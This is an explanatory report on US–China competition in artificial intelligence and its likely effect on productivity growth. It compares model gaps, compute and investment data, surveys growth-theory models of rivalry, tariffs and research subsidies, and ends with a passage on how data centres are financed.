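# US–China competition in AI and its effect on economic growth

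## What the two countries are competing over and how growth is measured

The United States and China have the two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries in the world, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a national goal. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and rely mainly on private capital. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind and receive more direction from the state. Both governments use industrial policy, which is government action meant to change which industries an economy develops. The US government also maintains export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Economists want to know whether these efforts raise or lower productivity growth, the rate at which output per hour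 of work increases.

The gap between the two industries has narrowed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. At that time, people in the industry generally put China about two years behind, according to Wu's *10张图，看懂中美AI较量*, a ten-chart comparison published on the Chinese news site Caixin in November 2026. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models in reasoning at a limited training cost. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 sells for much less than the American models it challenges. Both R1 and K3 are open-weight models, meaning their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt them.

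### Four meanings of leadership

People who say that a country leads in AI may mean that it has the best models, the most computing power, the widest use of AI across its economy or the largest share of foreign markets. Which country leads in late 2026 depends a good deal on the measure used.

The United States leads in AI models. Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, an essay published by Freedom Frequency on 12 November 2026. Two narrower measurements fall inside that range. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI looked only at cyber capabilities. According to its *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the level the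 best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Other figures make the gap sound much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Wu cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7% for March, and estimates that put the lag at about four months once Kimi K3 was out. The percentages and the months conflict less than they seem to, because a percentage compares two scores on the same day, while a lag compares the dates on which two countries' models reached the same score. If the best scores on some test rise by 5% in eight months, a model that is 3% behind is also about five months behind. The lag is more useful for economic purposes because it measures how long a business must wait for a Chinese model to match what an American one does today. Estimates of the lag vary widely, however.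 R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said in June 2026, on a podcast from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the lead was three, six or 18 months depending on whom one asked.

The American advantage in computing power, or compute, is much larger. Wang's essay puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar ratio based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time.

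The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would add roughly four percentage points to China's share and bring it close to the customs-based figure. This calculation is rough because it combines separate counts. Counts by owner or by location also miss the computing power that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, which US rules generally permitted when Epoch AI made its smuggling estimate.

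China lacks chips far more than it lacks buildings or electricity. Wu cites figures that put total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China. By Wang's count, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Domestic chips will not make up the shortage soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

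AI use across the economy is harder to rank, but many observers think it is where China is strongest. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to work rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do essentially any mental task that a person can (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). On the Brookings podcast, Chan said they want AI in factories, schools, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou 2026) reports a survey favourable to China's AI in the physical world, such as robotics and manufacturing. Wang cites another survey, in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. However, plans and optimism do not measure use, so they cannot show which economy gets more work out of AI.

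Which country leads in foreign markets depends on whether one measures use or revenue. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, from the Finnish asset manager Evli, cites a Bloomberg figure from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models' share there rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% at the end of June 2026. Chan noted in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026 that Chinese models had also overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. American companies lead in revenue. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to an October estimate by Epoch AI. A cheap model can attract many users but earn little revenue. Edelman described American companies that use Chinese open models despite their unease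 because the models cost about 5% as much as the American alternative. These savings may matter more for growth than who collects the revenue, because they go to the firms that use the models, wherever those firms are.

All four meanings concern rank, but growth does not. A government can extend its country's lead by slowing the other country down, and both economies may then grow more slowly than they would have otherwise. A country can also lose its lead and grow faster, if it makes good use of models that someone else paid to develop.

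### The dispute over the word "race"

American officials freely describe AI competition as a race. Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* opens with clips of them doing so, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, observed that the administration uses this language to explain its push for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies. Both guests, Chan and Edelman, rejected the word as too simple. Chan said that American laboratories are trying to reach AGI first, while China wants to spread AI through its economy, a goal with no finish line. Edelman thought the idea of a race had real force in Chinese politics and economics, but that people in the United States mostly used it to justify policies after the fact.

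In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder (2026) compared how US government texts, Chinese state media and online discussions in both countries talked about DeepSeek. They describe a loop in which officials cite a race to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions, and others then point to the spending and restrictions as proof that the race exists, which starts the loop again. Their best example is the chips behind DeepSeek's R1. US export controls led Nvidia to make a chip with reduced performance, the H800, for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek did well with it. A committee of the US House of Representatives took that success as evidence that the controls leaked and more were needed, while Chinese state media took it as evidence that controls could not work.

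The record of lobbying provides some support for the loop. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell to the military, urged a larger Pentagon budget for AI to counter China and then each won several government contracts. This sequence fits Liu and Widder's account, but it does not show that the budget would have stayed flat without the lobbying, and China did make real progress in AI over those years.

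Many analysts still call the competition a race. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race" that is widening into a contest between systems of government and economic models. Chan's use of the word has also varied. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan's explainer on Kimi K3, describes the race between the United States and China as arguably bigger than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

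The argument over the word "race" is partly about vocabulary, but it also concerns whether the rivalry causes spending that affects growth. If Edelman is right, much of the American spending would have happened without China, so its economic effects should not be attributed to the rivalry. Chan gives a further reason to think so, which is that the American laboratories are racing one another. If Liu and Widder are right, talk of a race does cause spending and restrictions, and those have economic effects even where the talk exaggerates the threat. Both views can be partly true. "Competition" is a safer word than "race" because it doesn't imply a finish line or a single prize.

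The two governments also talk to each other. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit produced an agreement on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), carried from the Chinese state news agency, reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. It also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation in "super intelligence", the White House's preferred name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes.

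The two countries are still competing commercially. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions that week, including on the overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also reports that the chip dispute remains unresolved.

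### How economists measure growth

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more capital, such as equipment, for each hour they work, which economists call capital deepening, or because firms produce more with the same capital and hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, and economists use it as a gauge of technology and efficiency.

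The standard way to separate the two starts from a production function, a formula for how inputs become output. Write Y for output, K for capital, H for hours worked and A for TFP:

Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α)

Dividing both sides by H gives output per hour, Y/H = A × (K/H)^α. In growth rates, that becomes the growth-accounting identity:

**growth of output per hour = capital share × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth**

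The capital share, α, is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Economists often set it near one third. It can be used as an estimate of capital's contribution to output if capital earns roughly what it adds.

If capital per hour grows by 3% in a year and output per hour by 2.1%, capital deepening accounts for one third of 3%, or 1.0 percentage point. The other 1.1 points are TFP growth. TFP growth is calculated as this remainder rather than observed directly, so it includes any error in measuring output, hours or capital.

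If rivalry sets off a boom in data centres and capital per hour grows by 6%, with TFP growth still at 1.1%, output per hour grows by 3.1%. Firms are getting better at turning inputs into output no faster than before, and the extra growth lasts only as long as the heavy investment does. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND gives the same warning about temporary surges in capital. Sytsma also counts labour quality, meaning workers' education, training and experience, as a separate component, whereas the two-term identity includes it in TFP. If better-trained workers contributed 0.2 points in the first example, TFP growth would be 0.9% in the three-part version.

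A country's TFP can also change without any change in an individual firm's technology. Labour and capital are misallocated when they would produce more in other firms, and moving them there raises national TFP. Large gains at a few firms, however, can leave national TFP almost unchanged. Sytsma points out that firm-level improvements raise national TFP only if they spread widely or if resources shift towards the most efficient firms. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the firms, industries and countries that could use it.

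AI makes growth harder to measure. National accounts miss much of the value of free services such as chatbots, and statisticians struggle to count the output of a hospital or a law firm. Sytsma gives the example of a company that spends $100 million on a factory, which the accounts record as investment. If the company spends the money on developing an AI model, redesigning its work and retraining its staff, the accounts treat much of it as a running cost. Measured productivity can therefore fall while firms adapt to a technology and rise later, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories around the motors. Weak productivity figures a few years after ChatGPT's release would be poor evidence that the competition is failing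 to raise growth, and strong figures might mainly reflect construction.

### The missing comparison

No one can directly measure how the competition affects growth, because that would require observing the same two economies over the same years without it. Comparing the years before and after the rivalry intensified is a weak substitute, because the rivalry has no clear starting date and too much else changed. The pandemic ended, generative AI arrived, the United States raised tariffs, energy prices climbed, and China went through a spell of weak consumption and high unemployment. Third countries are also poor comparisons because the competition has affected them too, through the American AI services they buy, the Chinese models they download and the chip controls.

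A further difficulty is that "competition" bundles four things, which need not push growth in the same direction.

- **More research effort.** Rivalry may lead companies and governments to spend more on research. That helps growth most where there are large spillovers, benefits that others receive without paying for them, and least where two teams do the same work in secret.
- **More subsidy.** Public money can pay for useful projects that private investors would pass over. It can also cause misallocation, or crowd out private investment that would have happened anyway.
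- **More restriction.** Export controls and severed research ties deprive firms of inputs, customers and colleagues. They also push firms to find substitutes. On the Brookings podcast Chan said that the chip controls were slowing Chinese laboratories, and Edelman that scarce chips had forced them to become more efficient.
- **Faster or slower diffusion.** Cheap open-weight models speed up the use of AI. Bans, incompatible standards and distrust of foreign suppliers slow it down.

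Each kind of study tests only one or two of these parts. Statistical studies of Chinese state support test subsidy. Work on American public research spending and on earlier rivalries, such as the space race, tests research effort. Studies of export controls test restriction, and surveys and trials of AI in the workplace test diffusion. National statistics reflect all four at once, along with everything else that affects the economy. Adding the separate results would not give the total effect of the competition, because the parts affect one another. For example, American chip controls give Beijing more reason to subsidise Chinese chipmakers, so part of the effect that a study attributes to subsidy results from restriction.

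## Growth theory on when rivalry speeds innovation and when it wastes effort

Growth models can partly make up for the missing comparison. An economist can run a model economy with and without a rivalry or policy, and treat the difference as the effect. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and none of the economists cited here fitted a model to data on AI, so their reasoning applies to AI better than their numerical results do.

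Most of these models treat growth as creative destruction, in which firms invent better products and take over the profits of the firms whose products they replace. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt half of the 2025 prize in economic sciences for this theory (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*). In the theory, competition reduces the profit that rewards innovation, but it also gives firms whose profits are under threat more reason to innovate.

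### Escaping a rival or giving up

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an industry with two firms that are either level in technology or one step apart. A firm's incentive to do research is the increase in profit it would get from an innovation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm one step ahead of its rival earns 100 a year and the rival earns nothing. If two level firms avoid undercutting each other, each earns 50, and pulling ahead adds 50. If they compete hard, each earns only 10, and pulling ahead adds 90. Tougher competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. But it gives a firm that is behind less reason to innovate, because catching up would add only 10 a year instead of 50, so the firm may give up.

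The research effort of a level firm in the model is

n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

where π is the leader's profit, Δ is the share of that profit that a level firm gains by pulling ahead (0.5 and 0.9 in the two cases above), and h is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying, without doing any research. Effort rises with Δ and falls with h.

Competition thus speeds up research in level industries and slows it in uneven ones, so its overall effect depends on how many industries are in each state. Competition also changes that mix. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so industries stay level for a long time and more competition would speed up research. Where competition is fierce, firms quickly break away from each other and the laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries are then uneven, and more competition mainly discourages the laggards. Innovation therefore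 rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U.

Aghion and colleagues found this shape in British data on 311 listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked where the average margin was about 5% of sales, close to the sample median. Innovation also affects competition, because a successful inventor can gain market power. To account for this, they used changes in competition that came from policy, such as privatisation under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and the curve kept its shape. When they used research spending instead of patents, the shape was similar but statistically insignificant because the sample was smaller.

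Later evidence on competition and innovation is mixed. A working-paper version of *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* (Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti, 2021) lists studies that found an inverted U among large French firms, a negative relationship in the United States and a positive one in Spain. One study of imports from China found that they increased innovation in 12 European countries, while another found that they reduced patenting by American firms, especially the less profitable ones. The American result would fit the theory if many of the exposed firms were laggards.

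AI developers in the two countries are more evenly matched in models than in computing power. In the theory, close rivals have a strong reason to invest. But American laboratories are also competing with one another, so the extra effect of Chinese competition could be small or even negative. The theoretical model also leaves out the possibility that state funding keeps a Chinese laboratory going when it would otherwise give up on commercial grounds.

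Open-weight models make copying easier, which raises h. In the formula, a higher h lowers the effort of firms that are level with their rivals, because a lead would not last as long. But easier copying also keeps more industries level. Aghion and colleagues show that when more industries are level, the curve peaks higher and at a greater intensity of competition. Publishing model weights may therefore reduce a single company's incentive to invest while increasing innovation across the industry.

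In the model, a leader does no research because the laggard automatically copies its previous technology whenever the leader moves ahead. This simplification fits AI badly. With more than two firms and slower copying, a leader would have good reason to keep doing research.

### Defensive and expansionary research

Ufuk Akcigit, Sina Ates and Giammario Impullitti extend this kind of model to two countries that trade. Each product has one established firm in each country, and new firms can enter and replace them. Tariffs and transport costs protect a firm at home, so it can keep its customers there even if it is somewhat worse than its foreign rival. They also mean it must be much better than its rival before it can export.

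In the 2021 version, which Akcigit and colleagues fitted to the United States and six other rich countries in the late 1970s, an American firm lost its home market once it was six steps behind and could export once it was eight steps ahead. In the model, firms do the most research just short of these two thresholds. A firm that could win back its home market with one more innovation does what they call defensive research, and one that is about to break into the foreign market does expansionary research. Firms comfortably between the thresholds do less. American patents from 1975 to 1995 show a similar pattern with two peaks.

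Akcigit and colleagues used the model to compare two possible US responses to Japan and Europe catching up. One was the research tax credit that Congress introduced in 1981, which together with state credits raised the effective subsidy from about 5% of research costs to 19%. They found that the subsidy produced a gain equal to 0.38% of consumption in every year from 1981 to 2016. Over periods shorter than about 17 years, it produced a loss, because research used resources that would otherwise have gone to consumption and higher American wages made exports less competitive. The best subsidy for the whole period was 54%, with a gain of 1.17% a year.

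The alternative was a tariff. It brings some profits back to American firms, but the model contains several reasons why it loses in the long run:

- **Worse inputs.** American producers replace good foreign components with inferior domestic ones, which lowers productivity at once.
- **Less defensive research.** The tariff moves the threshold at which a firm loses its home market further away. Many weak firms that had to innovate to survive no longer need to, and the loss builds up because later innovations start from a lower level.
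- **Little response from strong firms.** Most American firms were near or ahead of their rivals, and protection at home gave them almost no new reason to innovate. It even made exporting slightly harder, because protected firms hired more workers and pushed up wages.

The paper's short-run results for tariffs changed from one version to the next. In 2018, Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti found that a 20% increase in tariffs brought gains of up to 0.2% of consumption during the first decade. In the 2021 version, doubling tariffs produced losses over every horizon. In the published version, *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World*, Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti (2026) find that the best tariff is above zero only for a government that looks less than ten years ahead. All three versions find a long-run loss, which deserves more confidence than any of the short-run figures. These results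 all assume that trading partners do not respond. The 2018 version also considers retaliation, in which case the best policy is to keep trade as free as possible to avoid losing export markets.

They also find that the best research subsidy is smaller when trade is more open, because foreign competition already pushes firms to innovate. Governments that put up trade barriers therefore have a reason to subsidise research more, beyond any wish to replace the goods they can no longer buy. The finding does not show that barriers and subsidies together do better than open trade.

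The model is a limited guide to AI because its data end in 1995, a cutoff Akcigit and colleagues chose partly to leave out Chinese competition. The foreign subsidy in their experiment also stays close to 4%, whereas both governments now support AI. If China matched an American subsidy, the United States might not gain the profits it had hoped to take from Chinese firms, though products in both countries would still improve faster.

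An American ban on selling advanced chips to China works somewhat like a steep Chinese tariff on those chips, because it removes the best foreign suppliers from the Chinese market. The model implies that Chinese chipmakers that could already compete come under less pressure to improve, while weaker ones have a chance to win customers for the first time. Either effect could be larger. Meanwhile, Chinese AI developers have to work with worse chips.

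### Steering a rival's research

Governments usually justify research subsidies by pointing to spillovers, which private investors ignore. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, find that a country that trades has a reason to intervene even without spillovers, because foreign research changes the prices at which it buys and sells. If the country did not trade, firms in their basic model would choose the same amount of research as a well-meaning planner.

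The idea goes back to Paul Krugman, who argued that a country benefits when foreigners get better at making what it imports, since those goods become cheaper. It suffers when they get better at making what it exports, since its own goods then sell for less. Krugman took technology as given, but in Bai and colleagues' model it depends on research, so a government can try to steer foreign researchers away from its own strongest industries. It does so by setting higher tariffs in those industries, which reduce foreign firms' sales and therefore the return on their research there.

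A government may also want to slow foreign research in general while its own country is moving ahead. In a conference version of the paper, Bai, Jin and Lu show that the best method depends on whether the government can keep a promise. If it can, it announces a schedule of export taxes that makes goods expensive abroad today and relatively cheap later. Foreign firms then expect lower profits from future products and face higher interest rates, so they produce more now and invest less in research.

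The plan fails if the government cannot commit to it, because foreign firms know that when the time comes to make exports relatively cheap, the government will prefer to tax them heavily again. The government then has to subsidise research at home instead, which strengthens home industry and changes interest rates and foreign wages in ways that discourage foreign research. The model has no shortage of research for this subsidy to correct, even though the subsidy resembles ordinary support for innovation.

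Bai and colleagues use semiconductors as an example. In a world of only two countries, rising world demand for chips leads the United States to raise its tariff on Chinese chips, while China lowers its tariff on American ones. If both countries export chips to the rest of the world, each raises its chip tariff against the other. Each would also tax textiles from third countries to try to draw the other's researchers into textiles. Governments are unlikely to follow the textile advice, but it follows from the same reasoning as the chip tariffs.

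The market outcome in the basic model is efficient, so one country can gain only if another loses. Bai and colleagues mostly assume that foreign governments don't respond. When they allow retaliation, both countries are worse off, although the country that retaliates loses less than it would by staying passive. The export tax in their model also differs from chip controls because it works through prices and interest rates, while a chip ban takes away equipment that researchers need.

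### Competing for researchers and capital

Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf start from inputs to research that can cross borders. Fornaro and Wolf (2025), in *Tariffs and Technological Hegemony*, which they revised in January 2026, assume that the world has a limited supply of what they call innovation goods, mainly researchers and venture capital. A high-tech firm uses them to improve its product:

Aₜ₊₁ = ρAₜ + FₜIₜ

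Here A is the productivity of the firm's product, I is the amount of innovation goods it uses, F is the world's stock of basic scientific knowledge and ρ is the share of the firm's existing knowledge that stays useful for another year. Fornaro and Wolf set ρ at 0.85 and let F grow by 2.5% a year. A firm with a productivity of 100 falls to 85 if it does no research, and it needs to add 17.5 to keep pace with the frontier.

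The reason to compete for researchers is that they create more value than anyone pays them for. Each year a firm has a 3.7% chance of going out of business, and a new firm in the same country takes over its technology for free. Investors ignore the benefit to that later firm. If R is one plus the interest rate and η is the chance that a firm survives the year, the two returns are:

- private return = R − 1 = 1.04 − 1 = 4%
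- social return = R/η − 1 = 1.04/0.963 − 1 = 8%

Fornaro and Wolf set the survival rate so that the social return is twice the private return, the low end of the two-to-four-times range estimated from American firms. Firms pay for researchers and capital according to the private return, and the country where the work takes place keeps the difference between the two returns. A country that attracts researchers from abroad therefore gains at the expense of the country they left. With free trade and no cost of moving, the gain equals the loss.

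A tariff on high-tech goods can draw researchers to the country that imposes it, because foreign firms sell less and then cannot pay researchers as much as domestic firms can. That country loses output at first because it uses fewer high-quality foreign inputs, then gains as its own products improve. Fornaro and Wolf compared three policies, assuming the home country starts 50% more advanced than its rival, and expressed the results as permanent changes in consumption.

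| Policy | Home country | Other country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Home puts a 52.7% tariff on high-tech goods and the other country does not retaliate | +1.19% | −1.47% |
| Both countries put a 25.6% tariff on high-tech goods | −1.67% | −1.65% |
| Home puts a 52.7% tariff on high-tech goods and on innovation goods, and the other country does not retaliate | −1.61% | −2.50% |

Under the first policy, the world as a whole loses 0.13%. The tariff is high partly to deter retaliation. To win the researchers back, the other country would have to set an even higher tariff, and it would lose more from reduced inputs than it gained. If neither government can enforce a tariff above 25.6%, for example because firms find ways around it, retaliation becomes worthwhile. Both countries then set the highest tariff they can enforce, which reduces their trade and leaves the researchers where they were.

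The third policy fails because it taxes the innovation goods that the home country is trying to attract. Once the tax passes about 40% in this example, domestic firms stop importing them, and a country that started with a technological lead gradually loses it. Fornaro and Wolf cite the new American fees on visas for skilled foreign workers as one such policy. Computers are a difficult case because they are both high-tech products and research tools.

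These results seem to contradict those of Akcigit and colleagues, who find that tariffs hurt the home country in the long run even without retaliation. In their model, a tariff removes the competition that made weak firms innovate, and there are no foreign researchers to attract. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a tariff leaves demand for domestic products unchanged and draws researchers from abroad. In the basic version, all foreign researchers move and foreign firms stop innovating. If moving gets harder as more researchers come, the home country's gain shrinks and eventually turns into a loss. The case for tariffs thus depends on researchers being unusually mobile, and Fornaro and Wolf recommend research subsidies or public research instead.

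They also assume that useful knowledge stays in the country that produced it. This is more plausible for the skills of an experienced research team than for an open-weight model. The more knowledge crosses borders, the less a country gains by hosting the people who create it.

The most important assumption for productivity growth is that F grows at a rate Fornaro and Wolf fix in advance, so competition for researchers can change how productive each country is but not the world's long-run growth rate. In an extension, they let the supply of researchers respond to pay. A trade war then lowers researchers' pay, so fewer people do research and world productivity falls. They have not yet studied a subsidy contest, which could raise pay and bring more people into research.

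### Duplicated research

Extra research adds less to growth if two countries do the same work. As a hypothetical example, suppose the number of ideas each country produces equals the square root of its research spending, so doubling the spending produces fewer than twice as many ideas. Each country spends 100 at first and has 10 ideas. Rivalry then raises spending to 144 in both, and each has 12.

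The two countries will have some ideas in common. If 20% of each country's ideas are shared, they start with 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 distinct ideas. If the overlap stays at 20%, the extra spending raises the total by 20%, to 12 + 12 − 2.4 = 21.6. If rivalry leads both countries to pursue the same goals and the overlap grows to 40%, the total is only 19.2, so the world gets 7% more ideas for 44% more spending. At an overlap of 50%, the total is 18, the same as before the extra spending.

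Secrecy matters more than overlap here. If the countries share their results, each can use all 18 ideas at the original level of spending. If they spend 144 each and share nothing, each can use only its own 12. A rivalry that raised research spending by 44% but ended sharing would leave both countries with a third fewer usable ideas.

The example probably makes duplication look too wasteful. A second team that reaches the same result can confirm it, find a cheaper way to do it or stop the first team from charging a monopoly price. When Chinese laboratories match American models at a lower cost, at least their customers benefit.

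Akcigit and colleagues cite work by Jones and Williams, who found that the benefit of research to later inventors outweighs the forces that lead to too much research, including duplication and the incentive to take a rival's profits. This implies that private firms on the whole do too little research, so a rivalry that makes them do more should usually help. This is less certain for AI because a few companies are spending very large sums on similar models.

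### National gain and world gain

Competition can raise one country's income without raising the world's. Better products add to world income, but when profits move from a Chinese firm to an American one, or researchers move from Beijing to California, American income rises mostly by reducing China's. A study that measures only the country with the policy will count both kinds of gain as benefits.

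A country's subsidy can help or harm another country depending on how close the two are in developing the subsidised industry. In *Essays on Industrial Policy and Innovation in an Open Economy*, Baek (2024) models industries that improve slowly at first, then very fast after a breakthrough, and slowly again once mature. If a country subsidises an industry that is already mature abroad, foreigners benefit because they can buy its products more cheaply. If the industry is young in both countries, the subsidy brings forward the breakthrough at home but shrinks the foreign industry and can delay the breakthrough there. The foreign government then responds with large subsidies. Both countries would do better by agreeing to support the industry together.

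Older types of chips resemble the first case, since China is catching up in a technology that others have mastered. Frontier models are closer to the second, but the harm is smaller if the country that falls behind can use the other's models, because Baek's delay matters most when foreign technology is a poor substitute for one's own.

Subsidies can also benefit the world more than the country that pays for them. Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy (2022) find that a country that corrects its industrial structure on its own can suffer "immiserizing growth": it produces more, but its export prices fall so far that it ends up poorer. China could be in this position if it paid for open-weight models that foreign companies then used at very low cost. Coordinated policies do more good than any policy one country can adopt by itself.

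Theory suggests that rivalry speeds world productivity growth when it brings more people and capital into research, the rivals work on different problems or improve on each other's solutions, and the results spread. Close competition helps as long as the firms behind still expect to catch up. The world is likely to lose when the number of researchers is fixed and governments only bid against each other for them, when secrecy cuts each country off from the other's ideas, or when trade barriers spread through retaliation. It can also lose if subsidies keep labour and capital in unproductive firms. How often this has happened in China is a question for statistical studies.

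The conditions for a national gain are looser than those for a global one. A country can gain while the world loses if it attracts enough researchers or profits from abroad and its rival does not respond in kind. The United States and China are both large enough to be tempted to pursue such a gain and to retaliate if the other does.

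## Investment records and who pays for AI companies

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI, which used figures from the data company Quid. These totals don't measure how much AI raises productivity, but they are relevant to two questions from growth theory: whether rivalry brings new money into research, and whether investors will wait long enough for the research to pay off. The comparison between the countries depends heavily on which kinds of investment are counted.

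### The 23-to-1 ratio

The American total for 2025 was 23 times the Chinese one. In August 2026, ChinaTechNews (2026) attributed the same ratio to BMI, a research firm in the Fitch group, in a loose summary of a CNBC newsletter. It did not explain where BMI got the ratio, but the figures match so closely that BMI probably took it from Stanford HAI or Quid.

Quid's measure of private investment covers deals such as venture capital and private equity in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It leaves out government funds, acquisitions, share listings and large companies' spending on their own AI.

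The ratio has also only recently become this large. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply that American private investment was about 12 times China's in 2024, while its cumulative totals imply that it was about four times China's from 2013 to 2024. The ratio doubled in one year because investment grew by 160% in the United States and 32% in China.

In 2025, recorded investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was $163.6 billion in the United States and $1.5 billion in China, a ratio of about 110 to one. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Chinese laboratories may use money more efficiently, but much of their money must also come from sources that Quid does not count. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for example, pay their own researchers to develop models, which involves no investment deal.

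Quid may also miss many Chinese deals. Leia Wang's August 2026 article *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with Chinese investors, reports that startups in "embodied intelligence", mainly robotics, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the first nine months of 2025. That is more than half of the $12.4 billion Quid recorded for all Chinese AI companies over the whole year. These startups completed 610 funding rounds, whereas Quid counted 161 newly funded Chinese AI companies. State money and repeat rounds explain some of the difference, but it is large enough to cast doubt on Quid's total.

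### Laboratories and cloud companies in the United States

A few very large deals make up much of the American total. In 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $13 billion in another. Worldwide, only 28 of the 5,505 deals Quid recorded that year exceeded $1 billion. California companies received more than 75% of the American total.

Even without those two laboratories' funding rounds, private investment in the United States would have been about 19 times China's. The United States also had 12 times as many newly funded AI companies.

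The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run huge cloud data centres. The five largest are on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, as reported by Fortune (2026). Their average of more than $500 billion a year is well above all private investment in American AI companies in 2025. The spending has outpaced the hyperscalers' earnings, and some have borrowed to cover the difference.

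Some of the money AI companies invest returns to them as revenue. For example, a chipmaker may invest in a laboratory that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, studied 1,246 AI firms worldwide between 2021 and 2025. By value, 55.2% of the investment that AI firms received came through deals in which another AI firm took part. AI firms themselves probably contributed a smaller share, because Frost and colleagues counted the full value of each deal, including other investors' money.

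Deals between companies that also traded with each other made up 16% of deals among AI firms but 46% of their value. In most of these relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in. This can make business sense because a supplier, unlike an outside lender, can use a customer's orders to judge how fast the customer is growing.

Circular deals make investment totals harder to interpret. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, a deal database records $10 billion of investment and the chipmaker records $10 billion of sales, although no outsider has put in any money. Adding venture rounds to data-centre spending can also count the same dollars twice.

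### Borrowing for data centres

American technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits. In January, BIS economists (2026) expected that the size of the AI build-out would force them to rely more on debt, and judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. By October, Eren (2026) reported in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were financing a growing share of the spending.

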